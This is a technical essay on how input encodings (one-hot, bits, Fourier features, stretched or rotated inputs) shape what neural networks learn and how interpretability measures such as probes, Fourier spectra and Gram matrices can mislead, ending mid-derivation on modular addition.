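# How input encoding shapes learned representations, and what this means for interpreting trained models

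## From an encoded input to a claim about a trained model

An input encoding is the rule that turns an item into the numbers or tokens a neural network receives. Networks do arithmetic, so they need an encoding before they can learn, and there is nearly always more than one to choose from. A language model can receive the integer 417 as one token or as three separate digits, and an image classifier can receive a week of temperature readings as a line chart or as a bar chart. Encoding the same item differently may change the trained network and the account a researcher gives of it.

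Getting from an item to a claim about a model takes five steps. First, someone encodes the item. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the outputs match the targets. Next, a researcher runs a set of encoded items through the trained network and records the activations, which are the values its internal units take. The researcher then uses some measure to condense those activations into a spectrum, a score or a plot. Finally, someone draws a conclusion from this summary, for instance that the model arranges numbers on a circle, or that two models solve a task in the same way. A change of encoding can affect the conclusion through any of the steps in between, and how far the conclusion can be trusted depends on which step was responsible.

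### Four values, written two ways

Two ways of encoding the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 illustrate most of the ideas. The first represents each value as two binary digits, with −1 in place of the usual 0. The second, one-hot encoding, represents each value as a vector with a 1 in that value's position and 0 everywhere else. *From Artificial Neural Networks to Deep Learning for Music Generation* (2020) traces the name to digital circuits, where it describes a group of bits of which exactly one may be high, or "hot".

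| Value | Two bits | One-hot vector | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | no |
| 1 | (−1, +1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | yes |
| 2 | (+1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | yes |
| 3 | (+1, +1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | no |

Suppose the task is to report whether the two bits differ, a function called exclusive or (XOR), and the network is the simplest possible, a linear readout. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero.

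This is easy with the one-hot vectors. Weights of −1, +1, +1 and −1, with a constant of zero, give totals of −1, +1, +1 and −1 for the four values. Each value has its own weight, so all sixteen ways of labelling the four values yes or no are possible.

No linear readout of the two bits can label values 1 and 2 "yes" and values 0 and 3 "no". With each bit coded as −1 or +1, weights u and v, and a constant c, a yes for value 1 requires −u + v + c > 0, and a yes for value 2 requires u − v + c > 0. Adding the two gives 2c > 0. A no for value 0 requires −u − v + c ≤ 0, and a no for value 3 requires u + v + c ≤ 0. Adding those gives 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts 2c > 0. A linear readout of the bits can produce every one of the sixteen possible labellings except "the bits differ" and its opposite.

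The two encodings nonetheless carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other. A weighted sum is enough to turn one-hot into bits, but the reverse requires multiplication. With bits a and b, the one-hot entry for value 3 is (1 + a)(1 + b)/4, which expands to (1 + a + b + ab)/4, and the other three entries differ only in their signs. (*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) gives the same construction for bits of 0 and 1.) The only difference between the encodings is the product ab, which a weighted sum can extract from the one-hot vector but not from the bits. This product equals −1 exactly when the bits differ.

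Language models fall on the one-hot side of this contrast. They usually start with a learned embedding, a table with one trainable vector for each token. Looking up a row of that table is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by a trainable matrix.

### What a researcher records and measures

A network can still solve the task from the bits, but only if it has at least one hidden layer, a set of units between input and output. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) traces this requirement to Minsky and Papert in 1969. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* gives a network that solves the task with two hidden units. Both are ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The first unit computes ReLU(a + b + 1) and the second ReLU(a + b). The output is twice the first, minus four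 times the second, minus 1.

| Value | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | +1 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | −3 |

The output is correctly above zero only for 1 and 2. The middle column is a representation, meaning the internal activations or learned embedding vectors that a network assigns to a set of inputs. Here it is four points in a plane, two of which coincide. In a large model, the points have thousands of coordinates and nobody can understand them by looking, so we need summaries.

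One summary of a representation is the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries, so values 1 and 3 in the hidden layer have an inner product of 1·3 + 0·2 = 3. The Gram matrix determines all the distances and angles between the points, which people call the geometry of the representation. We can also compute a Gram matrix for the encoded inputs. The four values are the corners of a square when encoded as pairs of bits, with 0 opposite 3 and 1 opposite 2. When encoded as one-hot vectors, they are all equally far apart, so they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

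The geometry of a representation affects whether a classifier trained on some cases also works on others. In an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, the responses of three neurons to red and blue triangles and circles form a square. A linear classifier trained only to tell red triangles from red circles can then also tell blue triangles from blue circles.

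The covariance spectrum describes how the variation among the points is spread over directions. It is the list of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along axes rotated so that the activity along each is uncorrelated with the activity along the others. The bit pairs have a spectrum of 1 and 1, and the one-hot vectors have three values of 1/4 and a zero. The two hidden units have roughly 1.87 and 0.07, so nearly all of their variation is along a single line.

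A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a representation. A linear probe for "the bits differ" would succeed on the two hidden units, but no probe of any kind could tell value 1 from value 2 there, because their activations are identical. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success is weaker evidence than it looks.

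To check for such a connection, researchers use an intervention, which means changing an internal activation to see whether the output changes. When the small network receives the value 3, forcing its second hidden unit from 2 down to 0 raises the output from −3 to +5, which turns a correct "no" into a "yes". Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) did the equivalent in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using a network they had trained to report two unrelated properties of its input. They took the difference between the activation patterns that go with a property's presence and absence, and added or subtracted a multiple of it. This flipped the network's output on that property for every test item and, unless the change was extreme, did not affect its output on the other property.

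### The discrete Fourier transform

Many claims about numbers inside networks are claims about periodic patterns, and the standard tool for finding them is the discrete Fourier transform. It works on a list of values in a cyclic order. The residues modulo p provide one: they are the remainders 0 to p − 1, with 0 following p − 1 as 1 o'clock follows 12. The transform rewrites a list f(0), …, f(p − 1) as a sum of waves, where wave k completes k full turns over the list and so has period p/k. The strength and offset of wave k come from

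F(k) = f(0) + f(1)·w^k + f(2)·w^(2k) + … + f(p − 1)·w^((p−1)k), with w = e^(−2πi/p).

The number w is a point on the unit circle in the complex plane, one p-th of the way round. The power at frequency k is the squared magnitude of F(k). For a list of real numbers, frequencies k and p − k have equal power because they describe the same wave. An inverse formula recovers the list exactly from its transform.

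With p = 4, w is −i, so the sums are short. The list for "the bits differ" is 0, 1, 1, 0, which gives F(0) = 2, F(1) = −1 − i, F(2) = 0 and F(3) = −1 + i, with powers of 4, 2, 0 and 2. The power at frequency 0 reflects only the average, and apart from that average the list is a single wave of period 4. The second bit, which runs −1, +1, −1, +1, has all its power at frequency 2, a wave of period 2. The one-hot vector for the value 0, by contrast, is the list 1, 0, 0, 0, so F(k) = 1 for every k and the power is equal at all frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) generalises this case by encoding each residue as a cyclic shift of a chosen template vector. One-hot encoding is the special case where the template holds a single 1.

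When each item has a vector, as in an embedding table, the analyst takes the Fourier transform of each coordinate separately and adds up the powers at each frequency. The resulting spectrum depends on the order chosen for the items. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compute this spectrum for language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999.

### Computation, layout and measurement

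Suppose two researchers train the same architecture on the same task with different encodings, and write conflicting summaries. This can happen in three quite different ways.

The networks may compute different things. A linear readout on the bits cannot match one on the one-hot vectors, however long it trains. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) gives a less obvious case, using 39 target functions of two residues a and b. When each residue was fixed at its own point on the unit circle, the degree of the network's activation function determined which targets it could represent. When the embedding was learned instead, that pattern disappeared, and the product ab was the only target the network still could not represent. Such differences are the easiest to establish because they appear in the outputs, so nobody has to look inside the network.

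Alternatively, the networks may compute the same function but lay it out differently in their activations. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) tested what is in effect a graded version of the four-value example. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes, and gradually moved the cluster centres from a square, with each class on opposite corners, to an arrangement in which all centres were equally far apart. With the square, the layout of the hidden-layer activations bore little resemblance to the two classes. With equidistant centres, networks with tanh units, whose response levels off at both ends, largely discarded the input arrangement and grouped the clusters by class, while ReLU networks kept strong traces of the inputs. The layout therefore depends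 on both the encoding and the type of unit.

Alleman and colleagues changed the inputs before training. Changing them after training tests how a model handles a form that was rare or absent in its training data. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split the same prompts into different valid sequences of tokens and compared the resulting hidden states in the language model OLMo-2-7B. During pretraining, the average gap between these states shrank without closing in every layer they tracked except the last, where it grew.

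The remaining possibility is that only the summary has changed. The order of positions in a one-hot vector is arbitrary. If values 2 and 3 swap positions and their weights swap too, the linear readout gives the same output for every value. But the weights, read in order, change from −1, +1, +1, −1 to −1, +1, −1, +1, and the Fourier peak moves from period 4 to period 2. An analyst who took the peak as a sign of the network's method would wrongly report two different methods.

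A summary can also leave out what a network computes. In the two-unit ReLU network, the direction with about 97% of the variance puts the values in the order 0, then 1 and 2 together, then 3, so no single cut along it separates 1 and 2 from the others. A single cut along the remaining direction, which has 3% of the variance, separates them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found the same problem in networks that had learned to compute an easy property (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd), both with perfect accuracy on test data. In the last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers kept only the two directions of largest variance, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance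 on the hard one.

Two measures of the same vectors can also give conflicting results. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Transformer on identical text. The LSTM's number embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer's, but a linear probe for a number's last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM's embeddings and worked well on the Transformer's.

This matters because interpretability researchers infer a network's computations from its representations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the dependence on measurement ahead of every other principle for such work. It also distinguishes information that a network represents from information that it uses,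 and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does.

Interventions help with this, but Lampinen and colleagues describe a limitation in their 2025 essay. Researchers usually choose the targets of an intervention with the same variance-driven tools that found the pattern, so they never test features those tools miss. The essay's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built that way would compute correctly, but no simple readout would work on its internal states. It would also be too slow for many practical uses, which may be part of the reason trained networks tend to have more legible states.

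Most of the evidence comes from one encoding at a time. *VEIL* (Sooraj, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier work on classifying time series from images typically uses a single encoding and reports the model's accuracy under it. Jain and colleagues found that most studies of how language models react to altered prompts measure only behaviour, such as accuracy, and not internal representations. A Fourier peak or a neat cluster found under one encoding may well reflect the task, but it may also reflect how the inputs were encoded, and a study with a single encoding has nothing to compare it with.

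## Which changes of encoding gradient descent can notice

Some changes of encoding cannot affect what a network learns, and a short calculation can identify them before training. For example, applying the same rotation to all the input vectors has no effect if the network meets certain conditions. Stretching the inputs along one direction changes which parts of the task the network learns first, and the same calculation gives the size of this effect.

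### Rotated inputs

Gradient descent trains a network by changing each weight a little at every step, so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. Take a network whose first layer multiplies the input vector x by a weight matrix W. The result is z = Wx, and the later layers can do anything at all with z. For a single training example, write δ for the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of z. The derivatives with respect to the weights are then δx^T, a table that contains each entry of δ times each entry of x. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent replaces W with

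W − η Σ δx^T,

where the sum runs over the training examples.

Suppose a second researcher trains the same network on Qx instead of x. Here Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles, or equivalently that Q^T Q is the identity matrix. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the coordinates are all orthogonal. Suppose too that the second network starts from W' = WQ^T, with the same later layers as the first. Then W'Qx = WQ^T Qx = Wx, so the two networks agree on z, on the outputs and on δ. After one step the second network's first-layer weights are

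WQ^T − η Σ δ(Qx)^T = (W − η Σ δx^T)Q^T,

which is the first network's new matrix times Q^T. The relation therefore holds after every step, and the two networks have identical hidden activations throughout training. The same goes for test inputs, as long as the second researcher rotates those as well.

In practice the second researcher would draw fresh random weights rather than start from WQ^T. But if the entries of W are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, WQ^T has the same distribution as W. Two runs will differ, as they would with any two random seeds, but every statistic of the hidden activations has the same distribution under both encodings.

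*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves this for fully connected networks of any depth, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The proof also covers training with momentum and a penalty on the squared weights. The idea comes from a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng, which described tasks where learners with this symmetry need far more examples than logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

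Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. The weight update changes z for example j by −η Σ δ_i (x_i · x_j), where the inputs appear only through the entries of their Gram matrix. Wadia and colleagues prove that, once the training labels are fixed, the predictions depend on the inputs only through this matrix. The two results agree because two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix are always rotations or reflections of each other (after padding the shorter vectors with zeros).

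The symmetry makes some simple rules harder to learn. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input has a single nonzero entry, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry, so adding up the entries always gives the right answer. Suppose no training example has its nonzero entry in position 7. A test vector with +1 there and one with −1 there both have an inner product of zero with every training example, so a learner that depends only on inner products can do no better than guess. It has to learn the rule separately for each position.

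### Stretched inputs and the factor A^T A

Now let the second researcher use Ax, where A is invertible but not orthogonal. The fair comparison is between W and the effective map M = W'A, because M is what the second network applies to the original x. Its weights change by −η Σ δ(Ax)^T = −η Σ δx^T A^T. Multiplying by A on the right gives the change in M:

M becomes M − η (Σ δx^T) A^T A.

Training on Ax instead of x adds a factor of A^T A to the update. This factor is the identity only if A is orthogonal. If A multiplies everything by a constant c, the factor is c², and rescaling the learning rate and starting weights cancels it. But no single learning rate can cancel a stretch along only one direction.

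The simplest case is linear regression on two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, where we multiply the first feature by three. If A is the matrix that makes this change, A^T A has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. With small steps and weights that start at zero, the fraction of each effective weight that the model has learned by time t is 1 − e^(−9t) for the stretched feature and 1 − e^(−t) for the other. At t = 0.1 those fractions are 59% and 10%. The model learns the stretched feature at nine times the rate because tripling the input triples the gradient, and each unit of weight then moves the output three times as far.

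If there are more examples than features, both encodings eventually lead to the same predictions, and the difference matters only when training stops early. With fewer examples than features, the difference is permanent. For instance, there might be a single training example in which both original features equal 1 and the target is 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the original inputs and effective weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the stretched inputs. Both pairs of weights fit the example perfectly but give different predictions for nearly all other inputs.

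Wadia and colleagues studied the reverse operation, whitening, a linear map that removes correlations between features and equalises the variance in every direction. When there are at least as many features as examples, whitening makes the Gram matrix the identity, so the inputs become a rotation of one-hot vectors with one position per example. Every image is then equally far from every other, so a test image is no closer to the training images that resemble it than to the rest. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of CIFAR-10 photographs performed at chance when the training and test images were whitened together. Whitening also sped up training, sometimes cutting the number of passes through the data by a factor of a hundred. Without whitening, networks learn the high-variance directions first, which is useful when those directions carry the signal and the others carry noise,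 as seems to be the case for photographs.

### Renaming tokens, and moving from one-hot to bits

These results apply to encodings of a finite list of items. Renaming tokens under a one-hot encoding permutes the coordinates, and a permutation is orthogonal, so it cannot matter. The initial weights don't need to be Gaussian, as long as they are all drawn independently from the same distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves this for fully connected networks. This is easier to see with a learned embedding, where renaming only reorders the rows of a table that starts out random. Shuffling all the token numbers before training a language model, in both the input and the output, would therefore leave the distribution of trained models unchanged.

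Any other encoding of the items is a linear map A of the one-hot vectors, with the new code vectors as the columns of A. The factor A^T A is then the Gram matrix of the new code. (The update formula does not require A to be invertible.) For the pairs of bits that encode the values 0 to 3, its rows are

(2, 0, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2, 0), (0, −2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 0, 2).

Multiplying this matrix by the second bit's values, −1, +1, −1, +1, gives four times the same list. The same is true of the first bit's values. Multiplying it by the values for "the bits differ", −1, +1, +1, −1, gives all zeros. Switching from one-hot to bits therefore makes a linear readout learn the two single-bit patterns four times as fast and prevents it from learning the third at all.

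This analysis does not cover splitting 417 into three digit tokens. Splitting changes the length of the input sequence, and no matrix acting on a single input vector can describe that change.

### What breaks the symmetry

*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) lists conditions under which rotating the inputs does not affect a network's learning. The input layer must be fully connected, and its weights must start at zero or come from a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. Gradient descent must update these weights, and updates to all later weights must depend on the inputs only through the first layer's outputs. Most large models fail at least one of these conditions, usually because they are trained with Adam.

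Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, it reduces to SignGD, which moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount. A gradient of (3, 1) then gives a step along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), whose signs are still (1, 1), but rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction. The size of the gradient no longer affects the step, so the threefold stretch makes the effective weight move three times as fast instead of nine.

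The table shows which changes of encoding affect gradient descent in fully connected networks. The first three rows follow from the results of Li and colleagues, and the last row follows from the calculations above.

| Change to the inputs | Gradient descent, independent Gaussian starting weights | Adam, independent starting weights from one symmetric distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming one-hot tokens | No effect | No effect |
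| Flipping the sign of a feature | No effect | No effect |
| Rotating by an arbitrary angle | No effect | Can change the result |
| Stretching one feature | Changes the result | Changes the result |

*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that a small rotation of the data can change the shape of the boundary Adam learns. The data are three clusters of points in a plane, two from one class and one from the other, and the best boundary between the classes is bent. A ReLU network trained with Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learned a straight one. When the data were rotated by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than its original one. The boundary from gradient descent would turn with the data. The paper proves why this change happens for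 SignGD. On suitable rotated data, the two components of the gradient have the same signs for every hidden unit, up to flipping both, so all the weight vectors drift onto one diagonal. The proof requires well-separated clusters, with greater separation for smaller angles. The six-degree experiment doesn't meet these conditions but had the same result.

Results for transformers are milder. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Mixing all the parameters together slowed the training of a small GPT-2 language model by 16% and that of an image transformer by 96%. But mixing only the weights that lead into the same unit did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. This is the closest of their tests to rotating a layer's input, although each unit gets its own rotation. Training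 speed is also a coarse measure and could miss a change in the solution.

Such changes occur inside transformers. An attention head uses its query and key weights only through their product, so rotating both together doesn't change the model's function. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and their query-key products differed by 56% by the end of training.

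Singh also shows that a rule using only the current gradient matrix G respects rotations exactly when its update has the form H(GG^T)G, where H is any matrix computed from GG^T. For a first layer, rotating the inputs by Q turns G into GQ^T, which leaves GG^T unchanged. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves that Muon, a newer optimizer that sets all the nonzero singular values of its momentum matrix to 1, and a related method, Shampoo, also respect rotations. It also shows that Adam's dependence on the coordinates fades when gradients are far below ε, the small constant Adam adds to its denominator.

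Convolution breaks the symmetry through the architecture. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, and after a general rotation of the pixels no shared set of weights can compute the same outputs. The symmetry still holds for rotations that mix only the colour channels, in the same way at every pixel. This restriction is often an advantage. Li and colleagues construct a task that requires comparing the sums of squares of two halves of the input. A fully connected network with the symmetry needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the input's length, while a convolutional network needs only a constant number.

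Non-Gaussian starting weights also break rotational symmetry, because the joint distribution of independent weights is unchanged by every rotation only if they are Gaussian. If the weights are uniform, permutations and sign flips leave the distribution unchanged, but other rotations do not. The effect is probably small for dense inputs, where each unit sums many weighted inputs and the total is close to Gaussian anyway. The parameterization of the weights can also break the symmetry. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that replacing each first-layer weight with a product of two trainable numbers is enough.

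The factor A^T A arises in plain gradient descent on a fully connected first layer, but input covariance matters in other settings too. Wadia and colleagues found that whitening the training images also made a convolutional network perform worse, even though that network meets neither the condition on architecture nor the one on starting weights.

### The order in which a linear network learns

The ninefold speed-up is a result about a single layer. A second layer changes it, even if the network remains linear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for whitened inputs. Their starting point is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input feature goes with each output. A singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength s. If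 the layers start out aligned with these patterns, the modes do not interact. Write u for the product of a mode's weights in the two layers. When those two weights are equal, u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time in suitable units. Progress is slow while u is near zero, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight. Then u rises steeply and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first, with plateaus in between.

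Saxe and colleagues tested this on 32 orthogonal input patterns whose output features came from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a network with tanh units, although they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. One-hot inputs are also orthogonal, so the labels alone determine the order of learning.

When the inputs are not white, learning also depends on λ, the input variance along the mode, and the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − λu). *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) gives solutions that depend on both s and λ. Stretching a feature threefold multiplies s by three and λ by nine. If s and λ are both 1 before the stretch and u starts at one millionth, the stretch cuts the time for the mode to get halfway to its final value from 6.9 to 2.1, a speed-up of a little over three. The factor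 A^T A still applies, but only to the first layer. The stretch therefore multiplies growth by nine in the first layer and by one in the second, and the mode as a whole grows at the geometric mean, which is three.

This picture holds only if the input patterns of the modes are also principal directions of the input covariance, as *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) notes. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) works out a case where they are not. One input direction had 21 times the variance of every other, equivalent to stretching a single feature by a factor of about 4.6. The output depended on a direction 73 degrees away from it. The weights first grew along the input-output correlation, which the large variance had pulled to within 9 degrees of the stretched direction,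 and the loss fell sharply. The weights then turned towards the direction that determined the output. A researcher who stopped training between these two phases would find a network organised around a feature that mattered mainly because of its scale.

In two-layer linear networks, the hidden representation also depends on the input covariance and the input-output correlation. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses these two matrices to derive exact equations for the similarities between hidden activations. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes a similar sequence for two-layer networks with nonlinear units and small starting weights, in which units activate one after another and the loss drops each time. Training has been proven to approach this sequence as the starting weights shrink, but only in special cases.

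### Wide networks and their kernel

Learning in stages is typical of small starting weights. Networks that are very wide, or that start with large weights, behave differently: each weight moves so little that the output stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training. The network then acts like linear regression on a fixed set of features, namely the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight at the start. The inner product of these features for two inputs is a function k(x, x'), called the neural tangent kernel, and for squared loss the output at x changes at a rate proportional to

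−Σ k(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i).

The eigenvectors of the table of k-values play the same role as the principal directions in linear regression. Each eigenvector is a pattern of labels, which the network learns at a speed proportional to the eigenvalue.

For a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, the rotation argument implies that k can depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, no constant terms and inputs of length 1, it is proportional to

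k(θ) = (2(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle. That gives 1 for identical inputs, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.

One-hot vectors for the four values are all at right angles, so the formula gives every pattern of labels that averages to zero the same eigenvalue, 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. With bits, rescaled to length 1, each value is at right angles to two others and opposite the third. The eigenvalue is then 1 − 0 = 1 for either single bit and 1 − 2(0.16) + 0 = 0.68 for "the bits differ". A wide network trained on the bits can therefore learn "the bits differ", which a linear readout could not, but it learns a single bit about one and a half times as fast. On one-hot inputs, the same network learns both patterns at the same speed.

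### Fourier input features

The best-known use of this analysis began with networks that reproduce an image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. These networks produce blurred images when their inputs are raw coordinates. For example, two nearby positions, encoded with a constant 1 attached as (1, 0.50) and (1, 0.51), are less than half a degree apart. The kernel is therefore nearly equal for the two, and label patterns that change quickly from pixel to pixel have tiny eigenvalues.

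In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020), Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced each position v with a list of waves, a_j cos(2πb_j v) and a_j sin(2πb_j v), for many frequencies b_j. The inner product of two encoded positions is then

Σ a_j² cos(2πb_j(v − v')),

which depends only on the distance between them. For a wave with 32 cycles across the image, positions 0.50 and 0.51 are 115 degrees apart. The amplitudes act as stretches, so for a linear readout with small steps, tripling a_j makes the model learn that frequency nine times as fast. The researchers drew the frequencies at random and found that their spread mattered much more than the exact shape of the distribution. Too narrow a spread left the image blurred, and too wide a spread made it grainy.

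NeRF, a method from the same year that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, already encoded positions using a series of waves, each with twice the frequency of the one before, and the kernel analysis helped explain why that worked. Later systems often learned the encoding during training. *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed waves with tables of trainable vectors, which the network looks up by position on grids of several resolutions. These tables are similar to a learned embedding, and they made training much faster.

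### Inputs, labels and activation function

A kernel stays fixed, so it cannot describe how a hidden layer reorganises around the labels. Alleman and colleagues studied that process in networks with one hidden layer, using the four-cluster task in which they moved the cluster centres from the corners of a square to equal distances from one another. They trained only the first layer and fixed the output weights at +1 or −1, but training the output weights too made little difference. They described the hidden layer by correlating its Gram matrix separately with those of the inputs and the labels.

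Their explanation starts from the update of one hidden unit's weights w, which is

Δw = Σ ε_i f'(w · x_i) x_i.

Here ε_i is the output error on example i times the unit's output weight, and f' is the slope of the activation function. In a linear network the slope is always 1, so all units move along the direction that separates the two class averages, which is again the input-output correlation.

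The slope of a ReLU is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for the rest. A ReLU unit that responds to only one of the two clusters in a class therefore gets updates only from that cluster and becomes more specialised. The slope of tanh shrinks as the response grows, falling to about 7% of its maximum at an input of 2. A tanh unit that already responds strongly to one cluster therefore gets most of its updates from the other and ends up responding to the whole class.

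Tanh's levelling off at both ends or its symmetry around zero might be responsible. To separate their effects, the researchers also trained networks with modified ReLUs.

| Activation function | Hidden geometry after training |
|---|---|
| tanh | Follows the labels as soon as the classes are slightly separable by a linear cut |
| ReLU | Moves gradually towards the labels as separability rises, and keeps strong traces of the inputs |
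| ReLU capped at 1 | Almost the same as tanh |
| ReLU shifted so that its linear part includes zero | Somewhat closer to the labels than the ordinary ReLU |

The main cause is evidently that the activation function levels off at both ends, as tanh does. When the cluster centres form a square, a single layer cannot group the clusters by class, whatever its activation function. When the centres were equidistant, groupings of the clusters that the network was never trained to report became easier to read out during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks. Noise in the training inputs mostly affected tanh networks, which switched abruptly from following the labels to preserving the input arrangement once the noise passed a certain level.

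The researchers then generated random tasks with up to 32 clusters and up to 31 binary labels. They chose a Gram matrix for the inputs with a set similarity to the labels' Gram matrix, and gave the resulting points a random orientation, which by the rotation argument does not affect what gradient descent learns. As the input geometry became more similar to the label geometry, the hidden layer's geometry also moved closer to that of the labels in every case, and did so faster with tanh than with ReLU. In networks with five or ten hidden layers, the resemblance to the inputs faded from layer to layer while the resemblance to the labels grew, and the last layer was again closer to the labels with tanh than with ReLU. Convolutional networks trained on photographs showed the same difference between the activation functions, though its size varied.

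## Modular addition: the encoding's spectrum selects the learned frequencies

Theory about how an encoding shapes the features a network learns is most developed for modular addition. The input is a pair of residues a and b, and the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. The discrete Fourier transform lets us restate the result about stretched inputs in terms of frequencies. Under suitable conditions, a network first learns the frequencies that have large amplitudes in its encoding.

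### Residues as angles

Trained networks usually solve the task by turning each residue a into an angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p for some frequency k. Adding residues then means adding angles, and multiples of p drop out because they are full turns. Nanda and colleagues found this method in 2023 by reverse-engineering networks trained with p = 113. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), the embeddings hold cos ωa and sin ωa, the hidden units compute the cosine and sine of ω(a + b), and the score for each candidate answer c is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

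The hidden units have to multiply, since cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb, and no weighted sum can produce a product. Squaring can. Write A = ωa + s and B = ωb + t, where s and t are phases set by a unit's weights. A unit that adds the two cosines and squares the total computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

Only the last term depends on a + b. If the unit's output weight for answer c is cos(ωc + s + t), the last term contributes ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), plus a remainder that varies with s and t. Other units at the same frequency but with different phases contribute the same useful term, and their unwanted terms can cancel. (Networks can combine the angles in more than one way, known as the clock and pizza algorithms.)

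When p is prime, any single frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the margin is small. With p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 99.8% as high as the right one. Networks therefore tend to use several frequencies, whose scores all peak at the right answer but differ elsewhere. Nothing in the task favors one set of frequencies over another, so the choice has to come from the encoding or the starting weights.

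### How a template sets the order

*Alternating Gradient Flows* works out which frequencies are learned when residue a is encoded as a template x shifted by a places. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the shifted copies of x, and let X(k) be the discrete Fourier transform of x. The eigenvectors of A^T A are the Fourier waves, and wave k has eigenvalue |X(k)|², so the encoding scales wave k by a factor of |X(k)|. The analysis also subtracts the template's mean, so X(0) = 0.

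The network has one hidden layer. Each unit, with input weights u and v and output weights w, computes (u·x_a + v·x_b)² w, where x_a is the encoded form of a. The target is the encoded sum x_(a+b), and the loss is half the squared error averaged over all p² pairs. All weights start close to zero.

A unit with tiny weights contributes almost nothing to the output, so the paper calls it dormant. Dormant units barely affect one another, because none of them changes the remaining error. Each one moves separately so as to raise its utility, which is the average inner product between its output and that error. At the start of training the error is the whole target, and the utility equals

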